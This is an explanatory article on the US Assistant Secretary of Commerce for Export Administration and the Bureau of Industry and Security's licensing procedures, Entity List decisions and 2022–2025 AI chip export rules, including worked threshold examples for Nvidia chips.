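# The US Assistant Secretaries of Commerce for Export Administration and AI chip controls

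## What the Assistant Secretary for Export Administration does

The Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration runs the part of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that decides which sensitive goods and technologies companies may send abroad. BIS is the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The President nominates the Assistant Secretary and the Senate votes on confirmation. Few people outside trade law paid the post much attention until October 2022, when BIS issued the first of a series of rules restricting sales of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The post has had no confirmed holder since January 2025.

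### Export controls, licences and lists

An export control is a legal requirement to get the government's permission, called a licence, before sending a particular item abroad, or before supplying it to a particular customer or for a particular use. Most goods don't need one. BIS sets out which ones do in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which also cover resales from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country.

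The Commerce Control List (CCL), part of the EAR, describes each controlled item by its technical characteristics. Each entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090. An exporter unsure of the right code can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and *Part 750*, the portion of the EAR on licence applications, gives officials 14 calendar days to answer. A licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, and BIS can revoke it without notice.

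The Entity List restricts customers rather than items. It names foreign companies and other bodies that US officials reasonably believe are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on the list, each entry adds a licence requirement to those in the CCL and sets a policy for judging applications, usually refusal. An ordinary laptop may therefore need a licence for a listed buyer but not for another buyer in the same country. The U.S. Code also lets BIS require a licence without changing any list, by notifying a company individually that an export needs one.

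The State Department handles munitions licences and the Treasury handles sanctions, according to Casey's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, a Congressional Research Service report. Commerce controls AI chip exports because the chips are commercial products with military uses.

### Where the post gets its authority

For decades the controls had an insecure legal basis. The Export Administration Act of 1979 had an expiry date, and Congress let it lapse several times from the mid-1980s. Presidents kept the regulations in force by declaring a national emergency and using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 repealed most of the older law and gave the EAR a legal basis that does not expire. Under the act's policy statement, in *Chapter 58* of the U.S. Code, the government should impose controls only after fully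 considering their effect on the US economy, and only as far as national security or foreign policy makes them necessary.

The post was once based on section 15(a) of the 1979 Act. Its present basis is a provision in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. Congress gives the Commerce Secretary's export control functions to an Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, and provides for two Assistant Secretaries "to assist" that official. The provision does not give the two Assistant Secretaries separate titles or divide the work between them. This is why the White House's *Nominations and Withdrawals Sent to the Senate* lists Abby Warren, the 2026 nominee, only as "an Assistant Secretary of Commerce".

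In practice, one Assistant Secretary runs Export Administration, with its licensing officers, engineers and rule writers, while another runs Export Enforcement, whose special agents investigate violations. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Welcomes Bureau of Industry and Security Assistant Secretaries* described the Export Administration job when Thea D. Rozman Kendler took it as controlling exports of dual-use and military items, analysing the impact of the controls, supporting the defence industrial base, and dealing with Congress, industry and academia. Kendler also chaired the Advisory Committee on Export Policy (ACEP), the interagency committee that resolves disputes over licences. Chairing ACEP is the only role in the licensing process that a presidential order gives the Assistant Secretary by name. For nearly everything else, the office relies on authority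 that the law gives to a more senior official.

| Person | Status | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Kevin Wolf | Assistant Secretary | 2010 to 2017 |
| Richard Ashooh | Assistant Secretary | 2017 to 2020 |
| Matthew Borman | Acting | During the vacancy before Kendler, who took over on 20 December 2021 |
| Thea D. Rozman Kendler | Assistant Secretary | Confirmed 14 December 2021; served 20 December 2021 to January 2025 |
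| None | Vacant | Since January 2025 |
| Landon Heid | Nominee, never confirmed | Nominated 11 February 2025; committee approval 6 May 2025; later withdrawn |
| Abby Warren | Nominee | Nominated by the end of May 2026; hearing 23 July 2026 |

Borman, a career official, was the deputy in this office for much of the period. A leadership list that the Bureau of Industry and Security posted in December 2020 shows Borman as Deputy Assistant Secretary and no Assistant Secretary. The Government Accountability Office's vacancy record, *Assistant Secretary for Export Administration*, shows Borman as the acting official before Kendler. Heid's nomination reached the Senate's calendar. Congress.wiki's *PN25-17* lists a hearing, a favourable committee report and then the President's withdrawal of the nomination.

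### How a disputed licence moves upward

Suppose an American company wants to sell servers full of advanced AI chips to a data-centre operator in a country for which the EAR require a licence, and officials disagree about the buyer. Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995), sets the procedure for resolving the disagreement. Clinton issued it under emergency powers during one of the old Act's lapses. Section 750.4 of the EAR repeats the procedure in more detail.

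The review period starts when BIS enters an application in its electronic system. Within 9 days, BIS must check the classification, ask for missing documents and, unless it can settle the matter alone, send the file to the other departments. Defense, State and Energy may each review any application, though a department can waive its right for types of application it does not want to review. They have 30 days from referral to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite both a statute and a regulation. If a department misses the deadline, it is treated as having no objection.

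Mi-Yong Kim, a civil servant who ran the first level of dispute resolution from 2015 to June 2021, described each department's concerns in *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*, an article for Bass, Berry & Sims, the law firm Kim then joined. Defense considers whether the export would strengthen the recipient country's military, Energy considers whether it could serve nuclear weapons work, and State considers how it would affect relations with that country. Commerce is supposed to take a government-wide view, and it often supplies the economic argument. If a foreign competitor sells an equivalent product, a denial means that the American firm loses a sale and the buyer gets the equipment anyway.

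If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee. The same four departments are represented on it, but they do not normally vote. The chair, a Commerce employee appointed by the Secretary, considers the recommendations and any information the applicant presents in person, then decides alone within 14 days of the deadline for recommendations. However, the committee decides cases on commercial communications satellites and jet engine hot section technology by majority vote, and the 2018 Act also allows a majority vote on "emerging or foundational technology." An AI chip case could go to a vote at this level only if the chip counts as such a technology.

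A department that disagrees with the chair's decision has 5 days to appeal to ACEP. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone properly acting in such a post, must submit the appeal in writing. The Assistant Secretary for Export Administration presides over ACEP, and State, Defense and Energy send officials of the same rank or their deputies. Representatives of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA attend without a vote. ACEP decides by majority within 11 days of receiving the appeal, and the Assistant Secretary's formal task is to report the result. The chair, a career official one level down, therefore has more formal power over an individual case than the Assistant Secretary, a political appointee who needs a majority.

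The 1995 order also gave a vote to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, but the State Department absorbed that agency in 1999, leaving four votes. Kim writes that if they split evenly, the Operating Committee chair's decision stands. So if the chair has approved the servers and Defense appeals, Commerce needs only one other department's vote to keep the approval, because Defense needs three of the four votes to overturn it.

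A department that loses at ACEP has another 5 days to appeal, this time by a letter from its head to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary chairs the Export Administration Review Board, whose other voting members are the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. A deputy may sit in for a Secretary. The Commerce Secretary can also call a meeting on a case without an appeal. The board has 11 days to reach a majority decision, and a dissenting department then has 5 days to appeal to the President. The President can overrule the board, and the order sets no deadline for the President's decision.

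The maximum periods add up to 90 days (9 + 30 + 14 + 5 + 11 + 5 + 11 + 5), the order's overall limit for resolving a case or referring it to the President. A licence can lawfully take much longer, because the limit excludes time BIS spends waiting for information from the applicant, checking the buyer through government channels, seeking assurances from a foreign government or negotiating changes to the deal.

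Very few applications go through all this. Kim wrote that about 1% reached the Operating Committee and that 5% to 10% of its decisions went on to ACEP, or between five and ten of every 10,000 applications. Cases rarely reached the review board. These figures, from 2021, describe the traditional pattern, and Kim added that disputes had risen sharply after new restrictions on the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC, where the rules did not make clear what officials should approve. ACEP also has somewhat more influence than its small number of cases suggests, because its decisions guide the Operating Committee in later cases of the same type. Kim was an insider defending the process against a proposal in Congress to let a single department's view prevail, so the article's assurance that Commerce does not favour industry over security is not impartial.

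Only the departments, not the company, can take part in these appeals. If the decision is to deny the application, BIS must send the company a letter of intent to deny within 5 days, giving the legal basis and, where security allows, the specific reasons. The company has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS tells the company otherwise, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the letter, and the company then has another 45 days to file its own appeal.

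### Adding a company to the Entity List

A different committee, the End-User Review Committee, decides who goes on the Entity List. Its members are Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Any member can propose a change. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires the committee to vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless all members agree to wait. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one or modify its entry.

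A BIS rule in the Federal Register (2008) amended the EAR to let a listed company ask in writing for its removal. The members vote on the request under the same timetable, and the company cannot appeal the result through the EAR's ordinary procedure. One department can block a removal, at least for a while, but a member that loses the vote can escalate to ACEP, then to the review board and the President. ACEP decides by majority, so the Assistant Secretary, who chairs it, presides over a body that can take a company off the list despite another department's objection.

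This role is more limited than running the list. The committee's chair works in the Assistant Secretary's office, according to the contact line of a rule on the list in the Federal Register (2025), but is not the Assistant Secretary. An addition to the list during an Assistant Secretary's term shows that the committee voted for it, but not how the Assistant Secretary wanted the vote to go.

### Who writes a rule and who signs it

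Once the committee votes to change the Entity List, its decision counts as clearance from all the member departments, including any that voted against it. BIS then drafts the amendment and publishes it in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal of rules, with no further interagency review. The committee may recommend a change to the technical thresholds for AI chips, but the draft has to go through the regular review, in which the other departments comment on the text and negotiate changes. The White House budget office also reviews rules it considers significant.

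The public usually comments on export control rules late in the process, because the U.S. Code exempts these rules from the ordinary procedures for federal rulemaking, including the duty to invite comments before a rule takes effect. BIS can therefore issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the bureau has considered public comments. The Code also exempts export controls from the usual route to challenging a rule in court. The law does require the President to notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee in advance of proposed amendments to the EAR and explain their purpose.

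A published rule carries the name and title of the official who signed it, often the Assistant Secretary or a deputy. The signature proves who formally issued the rule, but it is poor evidence of who conceived the policy or chose its numerical thresholds. Staff draft the rule, other departments amend it, and the Under Secretary, the Commerce Secretary or the White House may decide the main points.

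Under the Entity List procedure, the End-User Review Committee can vote to warn a company by individual letter instead of through a published rule. The chair prepares the letter, and the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration signs it. Commerce has one vote on the committee, and the Deputy Assistant Secretary signs even if State, Defense and Energy outvote Commerce.

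## How Kevin Wolf and Richard Ashooh changed the control list, 2010–2020

Most of the legal tools in the AI chip rules are older than the rules. While Kevin Wolf was Assistant Secretary, from 2010 to 2017, BIS rewrote much of the Commerce Control List and used the Entity List to get commitments from a large Chinese technology company. Under Richard Ashooh, from 2017 to 2020, BIS asked the public which AI technologies it should control, controlled very little, and then extended US licensing requirements to chips that factories in Taiwan made for Huawei.

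### Moving military parts to the Commerce Control List

President Obama ordered a review of export controls in August 2009, before Wolf took office. The State Department's US Munitions List then covered weapons and almost any part that a manufacturer had designed or modified for one. *President Obama Lays the Foundation for a New Export Control System*, a White House fact sheet from August 2010, gives the example of brake pads for the M1A1 tank. Fire trucks used nearly the same pads. A company needed a licence to export the tank pads to any country, but it could export the fire truck pads almost anywhere without one.

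The munitions rules also applied to foreign products that contained American parts from the munitions list. A European manufacturer whose equipment contained just one such part needed the State Department's approval to transfer that equipment, even from one NATO country to another. For this reason, some manufacturers built satellites without any American parts.

Wolf, an export control lawyer before joining the government, defended the reform at a House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing in April 2013. The transcript, *Export Control Reform* (2013), shows him arguing that lighter controls on minor parts would help US and allied forces work together, give foreign companies less reason to design products without American content, and leave officials more time for risky transactions.

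The Defense Department reviewed the munitions list with State and Commerce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013), the July rule on military vehicles and ships, sets out two criteria. An item stayed on the munitions list if it was inherently military and warranted that level of control. An item of a type common in civilian use also stayed if its features gave the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage and it came almost exclusively from American suppliers. Items that met neither criterion but were specially designed for military use moved to the Commerce Control List.

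They went into new "600 series" entries, in which the third character of the ECCN is a 6. The last two digits usually match a category in the munitions list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. For example, military ground vehicles are in ECCN 0A606. *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations*, a rule the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published earlier, in April 2013, had set the layout of these entries. Paragraphs .a to .w name particular items. Paragraph .x covers unnamed parts "specially designed" for those items or for related weapons still on the US Munitions List. Paragraph .y lists parts so minor that they need only anti-terrorism controls, which apply to few countries. Some companies asked BIS to drop the catch-all in .x, but the bureau replied that nobody could list every part ever made for every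 military item.

The tank brake pad moved to the Commerce list on 6 January 2014, when the vehicle rule took effect. The tank itself remains on the State Department's list. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, now lists brake pads in paragraph 0A606.y.1. That entry requires a licence for China, Russia and Venezuela, in addition to the anti-terrorism controls. A company can generally send the pad to Germany without a licence.

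Even paragraph .y applies only to parts that are "specially designed" for a military item. Companies had read that phrase in conflicting ways for decades. Some counted any part with a slight modification, while others counted only parts with no other use. BIS wanted a definition that ten people with the same facts would apply the same way, and it chose a broad test followed by exclusions. The test covers an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance described in a control entry. It also covers any part, accessory or software for use in or with a controlled item, however trivial.

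The tank pad meets the broad test because it is for use in a tank, but an exclusion may still apply. One exclusion covers the pad if it has the same function and performance as a pad already in production for an uncontrolled vehicle, and the same or an equivalent form and fit. If the tank pad is close enough to the fire truck pad to meet that standard, it is not "specially designed" and 0A606 does not control it. Other exclusions cover screws and similar small parts, parts that the government has ruled are not specially designed, and parts whose makers can prove, with documents from the time of development, that they developed them for uncontrolled uses too. BIS accepted that its definition might cover more items than some companies' own interpretations had.

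The reform had critics in both parties. At the 2013 hearing Representative Ed Royce, the committee's Republican chairman, asked how the government would stop arms brokers from diverting parts once they reached Europe. Wolf answered that a new licence exception for 36 low-risk destinations covered only listed items for those governments' own use, and only buyers that had already been through US licensing. Representative Brad Sherman, a Democrat, asked whether anyone had checked if moving an item would encourage companies to export the blueprints and make it abroad. Thomas Kelly of the State Department did not answer that question, and said instead that reviewers had asked whether the item helped preserve the US military advantage.

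The economic case was also weak. Wolf told Royce that the administration had no dollar estimate of the benefit to exporters. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued in *More than F-16 Bolts* that officials had offered "scant or anecdotal evidence" that the old system was harming security or competitiveness. The brake pad example shows that the munitions list covered some trivial parts, but it doesn't show how much American industry was losing as a result.

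The reform changed less for China. In *Under Secretary Hirschhorn Remarks* (2013), Under Secretary Eric Hirschhorn, Wolf's superior, explained that foreign products containing any amount of the transferred American content would still need US permission to be sent there. Wolf's documented role was to explain and defend the programme, including to sceptics in industry. In a conference speech, *Remarks of Kevin J. Wolf* (2013), he joked that people went through five stages of accepting the reform, starting with denial.

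The reform also made BIS rely more on "positive" lists, which describe items by measurable features instead of by their designers' intentions. The later AI chip entries do this with thresholds for computing power.

### ZTE and the Entity List as leverage

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, depended heavily on American components. On 8 March 2016 BIS added ZTE Corporation and three related companies to the Entity List, after investigators obtained internal documents describing how ZTE could supply American equipment to Iran through other companies. BIS would usually refuse license applications to supply the listed companies with anything subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Steptoe (2016).

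Wolf signed an exception within two weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2016) restored the previous rules for ZTE Corporation and its subsidiary ZTE Kangxun from 24 March to 30 June. It did not cover the other two companies. ZTE had asked to be removed from the list and had made binding commitments to the US government. The bureau could renew the licence only if the government decided, "in its sole discretion", that ZTE was keeping those commitments on time and cooperating.

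The temporary licence gave ZTE a strong reason to cooperate, because the company could keep buying American parts but risked losing access to them every few months. A permanent cut-off would have left ZTE little to gain from helping investigators, and a fine would not have affected its supplies. BIS extended the licence four times, finally to 29 March 2017, according to JD Supra's *Continuation of ZTE General License Until March 29, 2017* (2017).

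That month ZTE agreed to plead guilty and accept about $1.2 billion in penalties, part of which was suspended. BIS then removed ZTE Corporation and ZTE Kangxun from the list. According to a legal notice from JD Supra (2017), BIS cited ZTE's cooperation as an important factor and added Shi Lirong, ZTE's former chief executive, to the list. Wolf had left office by then, and Ashooh did not start until September.

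The settlement did not last. In April 2018 BIS found that ZTE had lied about disciplining employees, and barred the company from any transaction subject to the EAR. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. President Trump then announced that he was working to get the company back into business, and BIS lifted the ban in July after ZTE paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow. Export controls had proved powerful enough to shut down a major Chinese company, so the President now took part in decisions about using them.

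### The search for emerging technologies

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018. Section 1758 requires a continuing interagency effort to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to US national security, and requires BIS to set controls on them. Officials must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread abroad. At a minimum, BIS must require a licence to export the identified technologies to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo such as the one on China.

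The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began with a request for public comment, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), published that November and signed by Ashooh's deputy, Matthew Borman. It listed 14 broad categories of technology, from biotechnology to hypersonics. The AI category named 11 kinds, including neural networks, computer vision, speech recognition, machine translation, AI cloud technologies and "AI chipsets". Most of these technologies needed an export licence only for embargoed countries, state sponsors of terrorism, and restricted users or uses. BIS gave the public a month to comment on how to define an emerging technology, how advanced each one was in the United States and abroad, and how controls would affect American leadership.

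Technology companies, trade associations and universities mostly asked BIS to keep any controls narrow and to agree on them with other countries first. They pointed out that researchers were publishing AI methods openly and that much of the software was free to download. Many also worried about their staff. The EAR treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so a broad control on neural networks could have required American laboratories to get licences for their own foreign researchers.

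The first new AI control came in January 2020, and it was very narrow. The Federal Register's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covers software for training a neural network to find objects in satellite images, aerial images and similar data. The software needs a licence only if it does all of the following:

- It gives the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, as positive and negative examples.
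- It adjusts the positive examples to a common scale, colour and rotation.
- It trains a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model widely used on images, to detect the object.
- It uses the trained network to find the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern.

The entry did not cover programs that did the same job without the graphical interface. Exporters needed a licence to send covered software anywhere except Canada, and BIS would judge each application on its merits.

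Ashooh signed the rule controlling geospatial AI software on 17 December 2019. It put the software in a temporary class of ECCNs that BIS had created in April 2012, during Wolf's term. The class lets the bureau control an item quickly, with the agreement of Defense and State, while the United States asks other countries to adopt the same control. An entry lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent ECCN. Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021) reports that BIS extended the control to January 2022. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) says the rule did not appear to come directly from the emerging technologies effort under section 1758.

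Critics blamed BIS for the lack of further action. In June 2021 staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded that the Commerce Department had failed to carry out its duties under the act. They also warned that the delay weakened the screening of foreign investment, because deals involving emerging or foundational technologies can face stricter review. The record supports the complaint, since BIS promised a separate notice on foundational technologies in November 2018 but did not publish it until August 2020, after Ashooh had left.

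BIS could point to new controls on 37 emerging technologies by October 2020, by its own count, most of them agreed with other countries. There was also a good argument against moving faster alone. A Chinese company could often get an equivalent AI method from Canada or from a published paper, so an American licence requirement would mainly burden American researchers. The factors that officials must weigh under section 1758 reflect this concern.

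That argument is strong for algorithms but weaker for chips, because companies cannot copy chips from a paper and only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. BIS named AI chipsets in the 2018 notice but did not issue broad controls on advanced AI chips until October 2022.

### Huawei and the foreign direct product rule

In May 2019 BIS added the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States to the Entity List. Federal prosecutors had already charged Huawei with violating sanctions on Iran. BIS issued a temporary general licence, as it had for ZTE, but this one mainly let customers keep existing networks and phones running.

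The listing stopped American companies from sending most chips to Huawei without a licence. It did much less to stop Huawei from designing its own chips and having them made in Taiwan, because Entity List restrictions apply only to items subject to the EAR. A foreign-made product comes under the EAR if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value, normally 25% for China. A Huawei chip from a Taiwanese factory could easily stay below that share.

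The foreign direct product rule can also reach such goods, because it extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Until 2013, according to the April 2013 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), it covered a foreign product only if the product was under national security controls, came directly from US technology under such controls or from a plant built with that technology, and was going to certain countries. BIS then extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign-made military items produced with 600 series technology, but it still did not cover an ordinary phone processor.

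In May 2020 BIS wrote a version specifically for Huawei. It marked Huawei and its listed affiliates with a footnote in the Entity List and broadened the range of US technology and software that counted. For a phone processor, the new rule worked like this:

1. Huawei's chip subsidiary, HiSilicon, designs the processor in China.
2. HiSilicon sends the design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the chip on production lines that include American machines.
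3. The chip becomes subject to the EAR because a marked company produced the design, essential machines in the factory are direct products of US technology, and TSMC knows that the chip is going to Huawei.
4. TSMC needs a licence from BIS to deliver the chip, even though it is shipping from Taiwan and the chip may contain no American parts.

A separate provision covered designs that Huawei had produced with specified American software. Chips already in production when the rule took effect could still go to Huawei for 120 days.

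The rule still let Huawei buy a finished processor that another company had designed, because no marked company had produced the design. BIS closed this gap in August 2020 by dropping the requirement that the design come from Huawei. In October 2022 it used the foreign direct product rule again, for advanced AI chips.

This approach carries the same risk that Wolf had described for military parts, because a foreign factory can escape the rule by replacing its American machines. But replacing them was much harder than finding another supplier of brake pads. In 2020 the most advanced chip factories could not practically operate without American equipment, so the rule could work without Taiwan adopting the same control.

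Ashooh was Assistant Secretary when BIS listed Huawei and when it issued the May 2020 rule, but he left on 16 July 2020, before the August expansion. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced both the listing and the May rule. The fact that Ashooh was in office does not show who proposed them or who worked out the new test.

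## How the 2022–2025 rules decide which AI chips need a licence

BIS wrote its main AI chip rules while Thea D. Rozman Kendler was Assistant Secretary, from December 2021 to January 2025. Under the rules, an exporter calculates a score from a few of a chip's specifications and compares it with the thresholds in ECCN 3A090. BIS issued the first test in October 2022 and replaced it a year later, after Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had released versions of its chips for China that fell just outside the original test.

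### What Kendler signed and said

Kendler signed both Bureau of Industry and Security rules that contain the tests, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) and its 2023 successor of the same name. Matthew Borman signed the January 2025 rule on chip factories.

She also explained the first rule to exporters, who had sent in more than 100 questions. Her *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022) credits the thinking behind the rule to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. Sullivan had said a month earlier that staying relatively ahead of competitors in advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible". This is good evidence that the strategy came from the White House, but it doesn't show who chose the thresholds.

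Kendler defended the controls at at least four congressional hearings in 2023 and 2024. According to The Washington Times (2023), she told the House committee on China that the effort now centred on advanced chip technology and equipment. In her *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2024) to the Senate Banking Committee, she described the bureau as "laser-focused" on problems including China's military modernisation.

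In her 2022 briefing, Kendler called work with foreign governments a priority and promised to propose the new equipment controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2023. Japan and the Netherlands, which also make advanced chipmaking equipment, adopted their own controls that year. White House officials led the main talks with the two countries, and the briefing is not evidence that Kendler negotiated those controls.

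### The October 2022 test

AI developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. The chips have to keep exchanging results, so a fast chip with a slow link spends part of its time waiting. The 2022 test therefore had two parts, and a chip fell under 3A090 only if it met both:

- It could exchange data with other chips, apart from volatile memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions.
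- Its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying speed by bit length puts both on one scale. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion at 8 bits. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest score counts. Makers may not use the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros in the data.

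An exporter needed a licence to send such a chip, or a computer containing one, to China, and BIS would usually refuse. The foreign direct product rule extended the requirement to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A separate control covered chips and other items for Chinese supercomputers above a set size. BIS also tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. When an exporter asked Kendler how BIS had defined artificial intelligence, she replied that it hadn't, because the controls depend only on the chip's technical parameters.

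The chip controls took effect two weeks after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule. BIS chose not to use the emerging technologies procedure in section 1758 because it would have had to invite comments first. Companies complained that they had no time to prepare. BIS answered in the 2023 rule that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and equipment. That is a fair reason for speed, but one commenter also said that BIS staff had not seemed ready to advise the public on the rule.

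### The October 2023 test

The second test dropped the data rate and gave the computing score a name, total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Manufacturers usually count this as two operations, so the formula doubles MacTOPS. In practice, an exporter can multiply the advertised speed by the bit length, as before.

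Performance density is TPP divided by the relevant chip area in square millimetres. Only silicon made with advanced, non-planar transistors counts towards the area. A chip falls under 3A090 if it fits any row of this table:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
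| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Without the density figures, a company could avoid the 4,800 TPP threshold by dividing one powerful chip into several small ones. Three linked chips, each with a TPP of 1,700 and an area of 280 square millimetres, would together exceed the threshold for a single chip, though each would be far below it. But each has a density of about 6.1, so 3A090.a covers it. To avoid the rule, the designer would have to spread the same computing power over much more silicon, which costs more.

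The lower thresholds could have covered chips for gaming and other consumer uses, so BIS excluded any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that is not designed or marketed for data centres. Gaming chips above that threshold, and data-centre chips in 3A090.b, can go to China under a licence exception if the exporter notifies BIS first. Officials then have 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

BIS also extended the licence requirement to more countries. The 2022 chip controls applied to China, and BIS added Macau in January 2023. The October 2023 rule added the other countries under a US arms embargo, where BIS would usually refuse licences, and a further group, including countries in the Middle East and Central Asia, where it would usually approve them. BIS included the second group because Chinese buyers had been obtaining chips through third countries. A company with its headquarters or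 ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country now needed a licence for 3A090 chips wherever its data centre was.

### Three Nvidia chips under both tests

Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its link runs at 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both parts of the 2022 test.

Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power as the A100 but a slower link to other chips, at 400 gigabytes per second. It needed no licence under 3A090. BIS later concluded that chips outside the 2022 test could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones, and it removed link speed from the test. The A800's TPP of 4,992 then put it in 3A090.a.

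After BIS issued the 2023 test, Nvidia brought out the H20 for China. It performs about 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits.

| Chip | TPP | Link, gigabytes per second | Approximate density | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

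The H20's TPP was 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. Its TPP was above 1,600, but its performance density was below 3.2, so it did not meet the criteria in the last row of the table either.

To keep the H20 under the threshold, Nvidia had to cut its computing power to less than half that of the A100, so the rule did reduce what Chinese companies could buy for training. But TPP does not measure link speed or memory, and Nvidia made both faster than on the A100. These matter a great deal when running a finished model for users, because the chip must keep fetching the model from memory. The H20 was therefore much better for that work than its TPP suggests, and its sale to China became a dispute in 2025.

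BIS could lower the thresholds again, but the rules would then cover more ordinary products, and designers would design chips to fall just below the new thresholds. It could instead judge each chip individually, but exporters would then lose the main advantage of a numerical test: they can work out whether a chip needs a licence before designing or selling it.

### Chipmaking equipment and American workers

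Controls on finished chips would achieve little if Chinese factories could make equivalents. The October 2022 rule therefore required licences for certain advanced chipmaking machines. It also covered any item subject to the EAR, however ordinary, if the exporter knew it was for making chips at a Chinese factory that produced any of the following:

- logic chips, which do the computing, with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below
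- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more

A further control covered parts for China's own manufacturers of chipmaking equipment.

The rule also required "US persons" to get a licence before shipping or servicing equipment for advanced Chinese factories, even if the equipment had no American content. The term includes American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. Earlier controls on US persons had generally applied only when the person knew the work would support weapons or another prohibited use. BIS argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military research made it too hard to know how the work would be used.

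The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) extended the controls to more types of equipment and moved them into existing list entries. It also relaxed the limits on US persons who work for companies from closely allied countries. Under the original wording, Americans at Dutch or Japanese firms risked breaking US law by doing work that was legal for their colleagues.

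### Memory chips and dishonest customers

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. In December 2024 BIS added a new paragraph, 3A090.c, which controls this memory if its bandwidth is more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the stack. This closed a gap in the control on finished AI chips, since Chinese companies could buy separate memory stacks and attach them to their own processors. The same package controlled more chipmaking equipment, extended the foreign direct product rule again, and added 140 entries to the Entity List.

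The next problem was customers who lied to chip factories, or foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs and may not know how powerful the finished product will be. Under the 2023 rule, more than 50 billion transistors together with high-bandwidth memory was a warning sign. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that this was inadequate because some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors were powerful enough to be controlled under 3A090. A customer could also order a chip just below the threshold and have another company package it into something more powerful.

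The January 2025 rule reversed the presumption. If a foundry makes a logic chip with an advanced process, BIS presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a and needs a licence for any destination. The foundry can overcome this in three ways:

1. The designer is on an approved list, which began with 33 companies including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla, or has temporary "authorised" status.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed destinations, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
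3. A packaging company on a second approved list, which began with 24 names, confirms the same thing.

The limit rises in later years for products without high-bandwidth memory. The End-User Review Committee decides who joins the approved lists. Foundries must send BIS a quarterly report of their sales to authorised designers.

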